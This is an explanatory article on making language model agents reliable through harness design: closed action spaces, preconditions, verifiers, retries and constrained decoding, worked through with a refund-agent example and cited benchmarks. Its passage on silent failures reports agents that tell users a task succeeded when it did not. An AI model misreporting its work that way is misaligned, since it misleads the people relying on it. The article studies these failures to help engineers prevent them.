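# Closed action spaces and external verifiers in language model agents

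## How a language model agent acts and how it fails

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. On its own, it produces only text. A language model agent is a language model that acts in an environment through software, usually over several steps. It can look up records, edit files, book flights or pay out money. Engineers call the ordinary code around the model the harness.

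Changing the harness can make an agent more reliable without changing the model. The harness can restrict the model to a closed action space, a fixed set of actions, so that nothing else the model writes takes effect. It can pass outputs to an external verifier, a check whose verdict the model neither produces nor can alter. After a rejection, it can prompt the model again, often including the error message. It can also divide a hard problem into parts that are easier to check. Each of these measures addresses only some errors.

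### The loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and the two alternate. In a shop's agent that handles refund requests, for example, the harness first builds a prompt containing the shop's policy, a description of the available tools, the customer's message and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model might then output a little reasoning followed by a request to call the order-lookup tool with a certain order number. The harness parses this output by searching it for a tool name and arguments in the form its code expects. If it finds a call, it runs the call against the shop's database. It then adds the result, known as the observation, to the record and builds the next prompt.

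The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a call, or when the harness reaches a limit. In Joshi's own desktop harness, described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), that limit is about 100 steps. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex run the same loop, but their harnesses also compact the record once it grows past a threshold, replacing old material with a summary.

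*Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) writes the action at step *t* as a_t = G(π, E, h_t), where G is the agent, π its standing instructions, E the problem, and h_t the history of observations and actions up to that point. Anything the model must retain about the request has to be in h_t, so a false entry there stays in every later prompt until something removes it.

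The model produces text, and the harness handles everything else: the prompt, parsing, permission, execution, memory and stopping. Joshi treats the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision". Because of this division, an agent can change while its model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update may alter the tools, the handling of context or the stopping rule.

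The harness can fail too. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned a public collection of failed agent runs, including 58 from Magentic-One. In 26 of the Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent, and in 25 of these the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. For 21 of those 25 runs, the collection lists another agent as the cause of the failure.

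### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is malformed output, which the harness cannot parse. For example, the refund agent might leave a bracket open, or announce the refund in a sentence without writing the call. *AgentBench* (2023), an early test suite for agents, calls this "Invalid Format".

An inadmissible action parses correctly, but the environment does not allow it in its present state. The agent may name a tool that does not exist, or use a real tool at the wrong moment, such as requesting a return for an order that the shop has not yet delivered. Zhao and colleagues distinguish actions outside the action set, which cannot run at all, from actions inside it that are invalid because their conditions do not hold. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated shop and airline customers, builds some such conditions into its tools. For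 example, a refund to a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error.

An action can also be admissible but wrong. The customer complains about a kettle, and the agent makes a permitted lookup of her latest order, which contains only towels. The closest category in the failure taxonomy of *UniACE* (2026) is an action that is formally valid but inconsistent with the goal. In this case, at least, anyone who compares the observation with the complaint can see the mistake.

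A silent failure is a wrong action that raises no error. For example, an agent finds the right order but refunds the wrong one of two items, receives a success message and tells the customer that everything is settled. This is a kind of admissible but wrong action, treated separately here because no part of the loop reacts to it. The airline tools in τ-bench allow such failures because the policy sets baggage allowances, but the agent fills in how many bags the customer must pay for. In the file-editing example of *Look Before You Leap* (2026), an agent overwrites twelve lines of a file that has shifted by one line, and reports success. A tool can also cause a silent failure by returning a success status with content that does not answer the request. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) addresses this case.

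The four measures reach these failures very unevenly.

| Failure | Closed action space | External verifier | Retry | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | Prevents it, if the harness enforces the set while the model writes | A parser is enough | Works, since the error is plain | Little direct effect |
| Inadmissible action | Stops actions outside the set; stops the others only if the set follows the state of the environment | Can test the conditions before the action runs | Works after a refusal | Can shorten the list of actions at each step |
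| Admissible but wrong action | No effect, unless the set omits the action altogether | Catches it where the specification covers the mistake | Starts only if a verifier or the environment objects | Makes the step small enough to check, or to put to a vote |
| Silent failure | As above | Must examine the content of the action or the state it leaves behind | Never starts unaided | Exposes intermediate results to a check |

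Retry happens only after a rejection, so it can be no better than whatever does the rejecting. For the last two rows, it therefore depends mostly on the verifier and on how much of what counts as wrong the verifier's specification covers.

### How errors compound

Suppose the refund agent needs ten steps: identify the customer, open the order, find the item, check the delivery date, read the refund policy, work out the amount, ask for confirmation, issue the refund, update the order record, and write to the customer. At each step it proposes the right action 90% of the time, a permitted but wrong one 6% of the time, and a forbidden or malformed one 4% of the time. These rates are assumptions to keep the arithmetic simple, not measurements. Suppose also that the harness has no verifier and no retries, so one error of either kind makes the whole request fail.

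If the steps are independent, an agent that is right 90% of the time at each step completes all ten with probability 0.9^10 = 34.9%, so it fails about two customers in three. The first mistake is a permitted but wrong action in roughly 39% of all requests and a forbidden or malformed one in roughly 26%. A twenty-step procedure would succeed 12.2% of the time. To finish 90% of ten-step requests, the agent would need to cut its error rate at each step from 10% to 1.05%.

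The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to the measured performance of AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If every subtask must succeed and each has the same independent chance of failing, the chance of completing a task falls exponentially with its length. The agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is about 6.6 steps for the refund agent.

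Independence is a convenient assumption but probably false. It ignores, for example, errors that the agent notices and undoes. If the refund agent caught half of its mistakes and reversed them before they did harm, its effective success rate per step would be 95%, and 59.9% of requests would succeed instead of 34.9%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared 31 failed runs of GPT-4 with 32 of another model and found a marked improvement in adapting to mistakes, where a weaker agent repeats the action that has just failed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for current models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds. On average across 14 models, 79.9% of the failed runs fell into a category in which the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup,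 even though the signal was available to it. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in the 95 failed runs they studied in full. In 68 of them, evidence of the mistake was present before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. Agents later replanned or retried in 34 runs, but never completely removed the false belief or plan. A language model annotated the runs, and no human checked a subset of its annotations. More importantly, the sample excludes runs in which the agent corrected itself and finished the job, so these figures cannot show how often agents recover.

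Assuming that errors are independent also ignores errors that cause others. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a small early mistake, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, stays in the agent's working record, and later steps reuse it as if it were correct. The result can be consistent with itself and still wrong. Wang and colleagues saw this reuse in 74 of their 95 runs. In the larger of their two collections, the original fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) manually estimates that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a question-answering benchmark), 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resemble errors caused by earlier errors. Judging whether a single step was correct is partly subjective on such tasks, however.

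In the strict ten-step model, it makes no difference whether one error causes others, because the request has already failed at the first. When the agent can recover from mistakes, the further errors matter because they give it more to undo and make the record appear consistent with the original mistake.

Steps also differ in how much they affect the outcome. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, 2025) disputes the exponential argument at the level of tokens, arguing that reliability over long texts depends on a handful of decision points. The same may be true of agent steps, though this does not follow automatically. In the refund agent's case, a wrong amount costs money, while a clumsy closing message does little harm.

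Requests also differ in difficulty. If half of them are easy, with 98% success per step, and half are hard, with 82%, the average at the first step is still 90%, but 47.7% of requests now succeed. Among runs still free of error, the chance of failing at a given step falls from 10% at step one to 4.7% at step ten. This happens because most of the hard requests have already failed, while the risk per step for each request stays the same.

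If an agent fails at a constant rate during a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR found that the 80% length was four to six times shorter than the 50% length. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably falls as a task proceeds. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) replies, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that curves of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

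Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data does not clearly support a falling rate for any model. For five frontier models in the older of two data releases, it suggests a rising rate, while in the newer release the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. Even the older result rests on untestable assumptions, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. The 34.9% figure is best treated as a baseline that shows how length makes success less likely, and it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

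### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Because a model samples its tokens, the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Two measures summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from code generation, where tests can be used to find a working program among the attempts. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench for work such as customer service, where consistency matters. If attempts are independent and have a fixed success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

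With the refund agent's 34.9% and five attempts:

- pass@5 = 1 − 0.651^5 = 88.3%
- pass^5 = 0.349^5 = 0.5%

Both lines describe the same agent. The first figure is useful in practice only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt and the failed ones do no lasting damage. If the refunds are real, four failed attempts may have paid out four wrong amounts.

Both measures need several trials per task. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for that task as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k trials that contain only successes, and then average over tasks. Pass@k is one minus the share of groups that contain only failures. Six successes in eight trials give a pass^4 of 15/70, or 21.4%. The shortcut (c/n)^k, which appears in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), gives 31.6%. With few trials, it overestimates pass^k on average.

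Because pass^k and pass@k are averaged over tasks, agents with the same mean success rate can score differently on them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% on the rest. Its mean is 35%, almost the same as the refund agent's. But its pass^5 is 8.2% and its pass@5 is 75.4%, so it is more consistent than the refund agent and gains less from further attempts.

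Real agents show the same unevenness. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts on average and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times (pass^20). If every task had had the same 66.5% chance of success, pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) and 10.9% all 20 times.

The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. *Bank-World* (2026) is a benchmark of banking workflows with eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts, while Claude Opus solved 17 at least once and six on all eight attempts.

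## Choosing the actions the model may take

A closed action space should be wide enough for the agent to do its job but narrow enough to keep the model from doing things nobody intended. To design one, an engineer lists the actions the agent needs, writes code that works out which of them the environment allows at each moment, decides which arguments the model may write freely, and adds actions for cases the others don't cover.

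### Listing the actions

The simplest closed action space is static, meaning that the model has the same options throughout the task. For the refund agent, the engineer can provide a tool for each of the ten steps and leave out tools for anything the procedure never needs, such as changing a customer's password. The agent then cannot change a password even if a customer tells it to in a message, which gives some protection against injected instructions.

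How the model names its choice also matters. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that invalid actions were common when web agents wrote out an action and its target in full, and much rarer when they selected an action by its ID. An agent that selects an ID is less likely to misspell a button's name or invent a link.

The most serious mistake at this stage is to leave out an action that the task requires. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers need an exchange and the list contains only refunds. No model can then handle more than 95% of requests correctly, and further attempts at the other 5% are wasted. Sometimes an agent can work around a missing action. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) describes a smartphone agent that could click, edit text and scroll, but could not long-press, swipe, go back or return to the home screen. Its workarounds were inefficient and unreliable.

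### Working out what the present state allows

With a static list, the refund agent could issue a refund before opening the order. A state-dependent list prevents this by giving each tool a precondition, a test that the current state must pass before the tool becomes available. *Turnslide* (2026), a method for generating practice conversations for tool-using models, has a simple example in which a car's engine starts only after the driver has locked the doors and pressed the brake. The test has to check the car's state rather than just the previous tool call, because the driver may have locked the doors much earlier.

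For the refund agent, the preconditions might look like this:

| What the shop's records show | Actions that become available |
|---|---|
| The harness has identified the customer | Open one of this customer's orders |
| An order is open | Find the item, check the delivery date, read the refund policy |
| The item has arrived and is within the refund period | Work out the amount, ask the customer to confirm it |
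| The customer has confirmed the amount | Issue the refund |
| The shop has paid the refund | Update the order record, write to the customer |

The harness should also remove actions from the list. For example, it should remove "issue the refund" once the shop has paid the refund, or the agent might pay twice.

These tests should read the shop's records, not the model's account of them, because a false entry in the agent's history can remain there for the rest of the task. *ToolGate* (2026) keeps verified values in a separate, structured state and lets a tool run only if its precondition holds there. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) writes preconditions as short Python tests, such as whether an earlier search has returned a result. Rephrasing a request cannot bypass such a test. In that paper's experiments, the harness rejected calls to unavailable tools on 2.3% of turns and returned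 an error message listing the available ones. On the next turn, the model chose a listed tool in 78% of cases and asked the user for clarification in the rest.

The alternative is to let the model judge whether an action is possible. In one setting of *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents had to do this, and choosing an impossible action ended the attempt. No model succeeded more than 40% of the time. The agents also had to gather information as they went, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from impossible actions.

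An action can be possible without being useful. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) compared six ways of choosing which tools to show a model, using four models, 100 tools and 102 simulated calendar, email and file tasks. Each tool came with a description of the information it needed and produced, so code could work out which tools were executable and find the shortest sequence leading to the goal.

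| Tools shown at each step | Average number shown | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% |
| All executable tools | 5.73 | 65% |
| All tools on the shortest path to the goal | 1.90 | 99% |
| Only the next tool on that path | 1 | 99% |

Keyword matching's poor results are unsurprising, because it can remove the right tool. The 65% is more surprising, because the right next tool is always executable and so was always on the list. Babu and Iyer point out that an executable tool may still be the wrong one, but that does not explain why models did better with all 100 tools. Shortening the list does not always improve results.

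The 99% result also calls for caution, because a harness that shows only one tool has already chosen the action, and the model only fills in the arguments. To make that choice, the harness needs a goal that code can read, accurate descriptions of every tool and a reliable record of the state. The tasks were synthetic, with one intended sequence each, and the tools returned prepared outputs. In a real shop, an agent with only one tool would be stuck if that tool failed or the customer changed her mind. The benefit also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with the full list.

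### Fixed choices and free text

Most tools take arguments, the values that the model supplies with a call. To issue a refund, the agent might have to specify an order, an item, a reason and an amount. If the customer has three orders with four items each and the shop recognises five reasons, the first three arguments allow 60 combinations. The harness can list all of these except the ones that the policy forbids. If the model also writes the amount, which can be anything from £0.01 to £100.00, there are 600,000 correctly formatted calls, and nearly all of them are wrong.

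The harness can usually avoid this. It can offer the customer's own order numbers as fixed choices, then the items in the selected order. It can calculate the refund from the price paid and the policy, so the model never supplies the amount. The same would work for the baggage count in τ-bench's airline tasks.

Some arguments make a closed action space open again. A "run command" tool is one entry in the list, but its argument can be any text that the computer's shell accepts, including a command to delete files or start another program. *Look Before You Leap* tests its checker on 9,930 shell commands for 482 command-line tools, and an agent could reach all of these through that one argument. Similarly, an engineer may add a database query tool so that the agent can look up orders, but unless the database account is read-only, a query can also change or erase them. A narrower tool such as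 "list this customer's orders" lets the agent look up orders without writing its own queries.

The message to the customer probably has to remain free text. Limiting it to templates would make it safer but less helpful when the situation is unusual. However, free text can do damage, for example by promising a refund that the shop has not approved. A closed action space determines whether the agent may send a message at this point, but it cannot ensure that the message is true, so a free-text argument like this needs a separate check.

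### Asking, stopping and "none of these"

An agent that must choose from a list will choose something even when nothing fits. The harness should therefore offer a few actions that leave the environment unchanged. "Ask" sends the customer a question and waits for the answer. "None of these" passes the case and the record so far to an employee. "Stop" ends the task. These actions should be available in every state, partly because the code that computes the other options may be wrong.

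Language models are not good at recognising when they need such options. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs by a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail in the request or a missing tool, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. A pair counts only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%.

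Some agents recognised a problem only after they had acted. When asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, they cancelled the booking, found no suitable replacement and reported the failure, leaving the customer without a flight. A state-dependent list of actions could have prevented this by making "cancel" available only once the agent had found a replacement.

Agents in Liu and colleagues' benchmark abstain by writing a refusal or a question in their final response, and the study does not test whether listing "ask" as an action makes agents use it at the right time. Listing it still seems worthwhile, since it is easy to add and gives the harness a clear signal to act on. The engineer should also track how often the agent uses it, because a refund agent could avoid every mistake by sending all requests to an employee and handling none itself.

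### Early attempts to narrow the choice

Researchers worked on this problem before language models could use tools. In text adventure games, players type commands such as "open case with key". Zork I recognises 697 words, which gives more than 200 billion possible four-word commands, and only a tiny fraction of them do anything in a given situation. Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, trained the small language model GPT-2 on transcripts of people playing 590 games. At each point in a new game, their system, CALM, proposed 30 commands. A second program then learned by trial and error which of these led to higher scores.

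Across 28 games that were not in CALM's training data, this combination achieved 9.4% of the maximum score on average. The previous best system without access to a list of admissible commands used handwritten rules and scored 5.6%. Picking at random from CALM's 30 candidates scored 1.8%, so the method of choosing from the shortlist mattered as well as the shortlist itself.

Cutting the shortlist from 30 candidates to 10 lowered the score to 5.6%, probably because the more complex commands did not make the list, while 20 or 40 candidates did about as well as 30. Yao and colleagues also checked whether CALM was leaving out essential commands. Their agent had sometimes reached much higher scores during training than it could repeat later. If it had repeated its best runs, it would have averaged 14.7%, more than the 13.0% of the best agent given a true list of admissible commands. The shortlist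 was therefore not the main limit on the agent's score.

The true list came from the Jericho test suite, which finds admissible commands by combining the game's verbs and objects, trying each command and restoring the saved game afterwards. CALM's definition of "admissible" also requires a command to change the state of the game, which would exclude most of the refund agent's lookups. Trying every command works in a simulator, but a shop cannot pay a refund just to find out whether the payment would go through, so its engineers have to write the preconditions or test actions on a copy of the database.

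Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, took the opposite approach and let the model write freely before translating its words into a permitted action. They used VirtualHome, a simulated household in which 42 actions and their possible objects combine into 47,522 permitted steps. A model such as Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, proposed several phrases for the next step of a chore. A smaller model then converted each phrase and each permitted step into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The harness chose a permitted step based on how closely it matched a phrase and the probability Codex gave that phrase, then added the step to the prompt before Codex wrote the next one.

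With this method and a better-chosen example in the prompt, the share of Codex's plans that VirtualHome could execute rose from 18.07% to 78.57%. But the share that human judges considered correct fell from 64.87% to 54.88%. The larger GPT-3 model's plans also became executable more often and were judged correct less often. Some of the errors came from phrases that contained several actions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which no single action matched well.

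Others came from actions missing from VirtualHome. If no permitted step was similar enough, the harness ended the plan early, like an automatic "none of these" option. This avoided a bad match but left the plan incomplete. The list of permitted actions also didn't change with the state of the environment, so a translated plan could still include taking milk from a closed fridge. Translating forbidden output into permitted actions makes more plans run, but the number that run is a poor measure of how many are right.

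### Letting a model write the rules

Writing preconditions by hand takes time and must be repeated for each new environment. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a language model write them instead. The Google DeepMind researchers were responding to a Kaggle chess competition between language models. Illegal moves, which a chess program can avoid with ordinary code, caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models.

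They describe three designs, which divide the work between code and the model in different ways:

- In an action filter, code produces a set of legal moves and the model ranks them.
- In an action verifier, the model proposes a move and code checks it. If the move is illegal, the harness asks again, with a warning in the prompt.
- In a policy written entirely in code, the program chooses the move itself, and no language model takes part in the game.

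For the refund agent, a filter would show the model the refunds the policy allows, and a verifier would check the refund the model wrote. The third design would be a conventional refund program. Most of the experiments use the verifier.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two functions for each game, one that proposed a legal move and one that judged whether a given move was legal. The researchers ran this code in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps, and stopped a run as soon as the code crashed or made an illegal move. The model then received up to five failed steps with their error messages and revised the code. It revised both functions if the checking function had approved the illegal move, but only the proposing function if the checking function had correctly rejected it.

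The system kept many versions of the code and chose which to revise next, favouring the most successful but sometimes trying less certain ones. It measured success as the share of moves that were legal, and stopped when this reached 100% or time ran out. This took 14.5 rounds on average, though chess took 64 and many simpler games took only one or two.

The researchers used 145 games from the TextArena collection, leaving out nine in which players act through free-form text or conversation. They also removed lists of available moves from the game descriptions so the code could not copy them. In new test runs, the finished code made only legal moves in all 145 games.

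That result applies to the moves that the code itself proposed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played 16 single-player games with the verifier, between 96.6% and 100% of its moves were legal, depending on the game. This was still a large improvement in some games, such as a peg-jumping puzzle where the share of legal moves rose from 68.0% to 98.3%. The refinement rules also focus on illegal moves and, as described, give the model no reason to fix a checking function that rejects legal moves, which could leave the player without its best option.

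Fewer illegal moves did lead to better play. In 16 two-player games, with 40 matches each, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the verifier won 56.3% of matches against the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the verifier, it won 64.8%. In the single-player games, where the reward ranges from 0 to 1, the results were:

| Player | Average reward in 16 games |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning | 0.635 |
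| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the verifier | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 0.844 |
| Policy written entirely in code | 0.870 |

With the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight games and tied in five. With only 20 matches per game, some of the differences are probably noise. In one game, Flash made almost no illegal moves without the verifier, yet its reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208 with it.

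The policy written in code performed best overall, but GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning beat it in five games, lost in three and tied in eight. The system optimised these policies for reward as well as legality, which took 89.4 rounds on average. The finished policies cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640. The researchers did not try this design on two-player games, where a program would have to anticipate an opponent.

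Legal moves can still be bad. In the fifteen puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, the verifier raised the share of legal moves from 84.7% to 96.6%, but it raised the average reward only from 0.107 to 0.162. Stronger models also have less to gain from a verifier. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning made almost no illegal moves in 15 of the 16 single-player games. In the other, the peg-jumping puzzle, more than a fifth of its moves were illegal.

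### Showing the model the list

Once the harness has the admissible actions, it can include them in the prompt. For instance, a baseline text-game agent in *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) receives the exact list of admissible actions on every turn and must copy one of them.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) mainly study a training method in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, but they tested every agent on ALFWorld's household chores both with and without a list of admissible actions. Without the list, the prompt described eleven types of action, such as "open (receptacle)", and the agent had to write a complete command. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and open. It made 64 attempts at each task, with at most 30 steps per attempt.

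| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before further training | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt (pass@1) | 11.48% | 0.02% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) | 56.20% | 1.09% |
| Steps on which no action ran | 63.28% | 98.38% |
| Steps spent repeating a cycle | 24.69% | 66.30% |

The agent carried out about ten or eleven actions per attempt with the list, but only about one action every two attempts without it. Without the list, it therefore had little chance to fail in any other way.

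Training the model to predict what it would observe next improved the results in both settings, but the trained agent still succeeded far more often with the list (37.30% of attempts) than without it (8.95%). The list shows the model both which actions are possible and exactly how to phrase them, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects. A larger model would probably need less help with the phrasing.

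The untrained model was given the list of admissible actions, but nothing made it choose from the list, and it wasted almost two thirds of its steps. The ALFWorld prompt in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) also included the admissible actions. Only 0.5% of the agents' turns had an invalid format, but another 11.8% contained a well-formed action that was not on the list. To rule out such actions, the harness has to enforce the list, for example by blocking forbidden tokens while the model writes.

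### What the refund agent gains

Suppose the harness does enforce the list, so that the refund agent has to propose something else in the 4% of cases where its proposal would have been forbidden or malformed. If that 4% is spread over the permitted actions in proportion to their current shares, the agent is right at each step with probability 0.90/0.96 = 93.75%. All ten steps then succeed with probability 0.9375^10 = 52.4%, compared with 34.9% before.

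The proportional spread is a fairly optimistic assumption. If every blocked proposal became the right action, the success rate per step would be 94%, and 53.9% of requests would succeed. If every blocked proposal became a permitted but wrong action, the rate per step would stay at 90%, and 34.9% of requests would succeed. The true figure could be anywhere between the two. A model may well propose forbidden actions mostly at steps it finds difficult, in which case its next choice is also less likely than usual to be right. Huang and colleagues' plans show that actions can become less correct as they become permissible.

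A closed action space does not prevent actions that are permitted but wrong. In the original calculation, such an action was the first mistake in about 39% of requests. With the closed action space and the proportional spread, this rises to 47.6%, because some requests that used to stop at a forbidden action now continue and go wrong in a permitted way. The agent fails less often overall, but more customers receive a wrong refund or answer instead of an error message.

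Stricter preconditions can reduce this number by turning wrong actions into forbidden ones. For example, if the list left out items that are too old to return, the agent could no longer refund them by mistake. If rules like this caught a third of the permitted but wrong proposals, then with the same proportional spread, the agent would be right 95.7% of the time at each step, and 64.7% of requests would succeed. But if the new rules also excluded the right action at one step in a hundred, success would fall back to 58.5%.

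## Enforcing the permitted set while the model writes

A model can produce an action that isn't on the list of permitted actions in its prompt. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking, at each step, every token that would break a given grammar or list. The software that generates the tokens has to support it. Engineers who run the model on their own machines can impose any grammar, while a commercial provider may offer constrained decoding only for certain formats.

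### Masking one token at a time

Normally, the software can draw any token in the model's vocabulary, according to the probabilities the model assigns. With constrained decoding, it first works out which tokens could come next in a permitted output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This filter is called a mask. The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to one.

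Suppose the refund agent may either open an order or ask the customer a question, so the only permitted outputs are "open_order" and "ask_customer".

| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| open | 45% | 60% |
| ask | 30% | 40% |
| issue | 20% | 0% |
| Sure | 5% | 0% |

The software excludes "issue" because it would begin a refund, which the preconditions do not allow yet, and "Sure" because it would begin a chatty sentence. If the software draws "open", only "_order" can follow, so "_order" gets a probability of 100%, however low a probability the model assigned it.

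To build the mask, the software needs a description of the permitted outputs. For a list or a simple pattern such as "exactly four letters", it can use a finite automaton, a set of states connected by arrows. Each token moves the automaton along an arrow to a new state, and the arrows leaving the current state show which tokens may come next. Formats with nested brackets, such as JSON, generally need a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves. Most tools expect their arguments in JSON. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) reports that the Outlines library uses automata, while XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars.

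The harness can write a new grammar for every step, so the mask can enforce a list of actions that changes with the state.

### Why masking cannot make the right answer less likely

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot reduce the chance of the right answer under certain conditions. Let P(s) be the model's probability for token s, given the prompt, the reasoning and the part of the answer already written. Let Z be the total probability of all permitted tokens at that point, which is 0.75 in the table above. The masked probability is then:

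- P_C(s) = P(s) / Z if the mask permits s
- P_C(s) = 0 if it does not

Multiplying these over an answer Y of T tokens gives, for any permitted answer:

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Each Z is greater than zero and at most one, so dividing by their product cannot lower the probability. If Y is the right answer, masking therefore never makes it less likely, and makes it more likely if the mask removes a token the model might have chosen at any step.

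The same is true if the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random. If the model would have written the right answer without the mask, the mask blocks none of that answer's tokens, and each remains the most probable at its step.

The proof compares two runs with the same prompt and the same finished reasoning, and it assumes that the mask permits the right answer. It also counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong. Some models, for example, wrap their JSON in Markdown code fences. If the harness would accept the fences but the grammar forbids them, the mask can block answers that would have worked.

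### When a permitted start leads nowhere

The proof does not compare masking with discarding invalid outputs and trying again. Suppose a customer wants a refund, and the agent's first token commits it to one of two tools. Token A, with a probability of 60%, begins an exchange. Token B, with a probability of 40%, begins a refund, so the right answer is B with a valid ending. After A, the model reaches a valid ending only 10% of the time, because it usually names a replacement that the shop does not stock. After B, it reaches a valid ending 90% of the time.

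| Method | Right: valid refund | Wrong: valid exchange | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 36% | 6% | 58% |
| Masking | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Discarding invalid outputs and resampling | 86% | 14% | 0% |

The mask cannot block A, because at least one valid exchange exists. After the software draws A, the mask forces the model to complete a valid exchange, when normally it would have made a detectable error. The chance of the right answer rises from 36% to 40%, as the proof requires, but the chance of a valid wrong answer rises from 6% to 60%.

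Resampling discards each invalid attempt, including its first token, and starts again until one is valid. Of all attempts, 42% are valid and 36% are right, so the final answer is right with probability 36/42, or 86%. Getting a valid answer takes 2.4 attempts on average.

Resampling is not always better. If the customer had wanted an exchange, masking would have been right 60% of the time and resampling only 14%. Resampling is more accurate when difficulty finishing an answer is a sign that the answer began badly. That seems more plausible here, since a model may well invent a replacement because the customer never asked for one, but it is not guaranteed.

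The difference disappears if the model makes its whole choice in one token. The harness could number complete calls, with 1 for refunding the kettle and 2 for exchanging it for a particular toaster. Masking would then give the same probabilities as resampling, without the extra attempts. But a model may choose differently between numbers than between names, so this is worth testing.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

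Grammar-aligned decoding tries to produce the distribution that resampling would give, without discarding most of the attempts. For this, the software needs to know how likely each possible next token is to lead to a valid ending. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact formula:

P(s, given a valid ending) = P(s) × h(after s) / h(before s)

Here h is the probability that the model, writing without a mask, will finish with a valid output. In the example, h is 0.42 at the start and 0.9 after B, so B should have a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.42, or 86%. Ordinary masking only checks whether h is greater than zero.

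This can distort the results a great deal. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives every string of five binary digits the same probability, and a grammar under which a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. The grammar permits 17 strings, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17. Masking gives it 1/2, because half of all strings start with 0 and the mask then permits only zeros.

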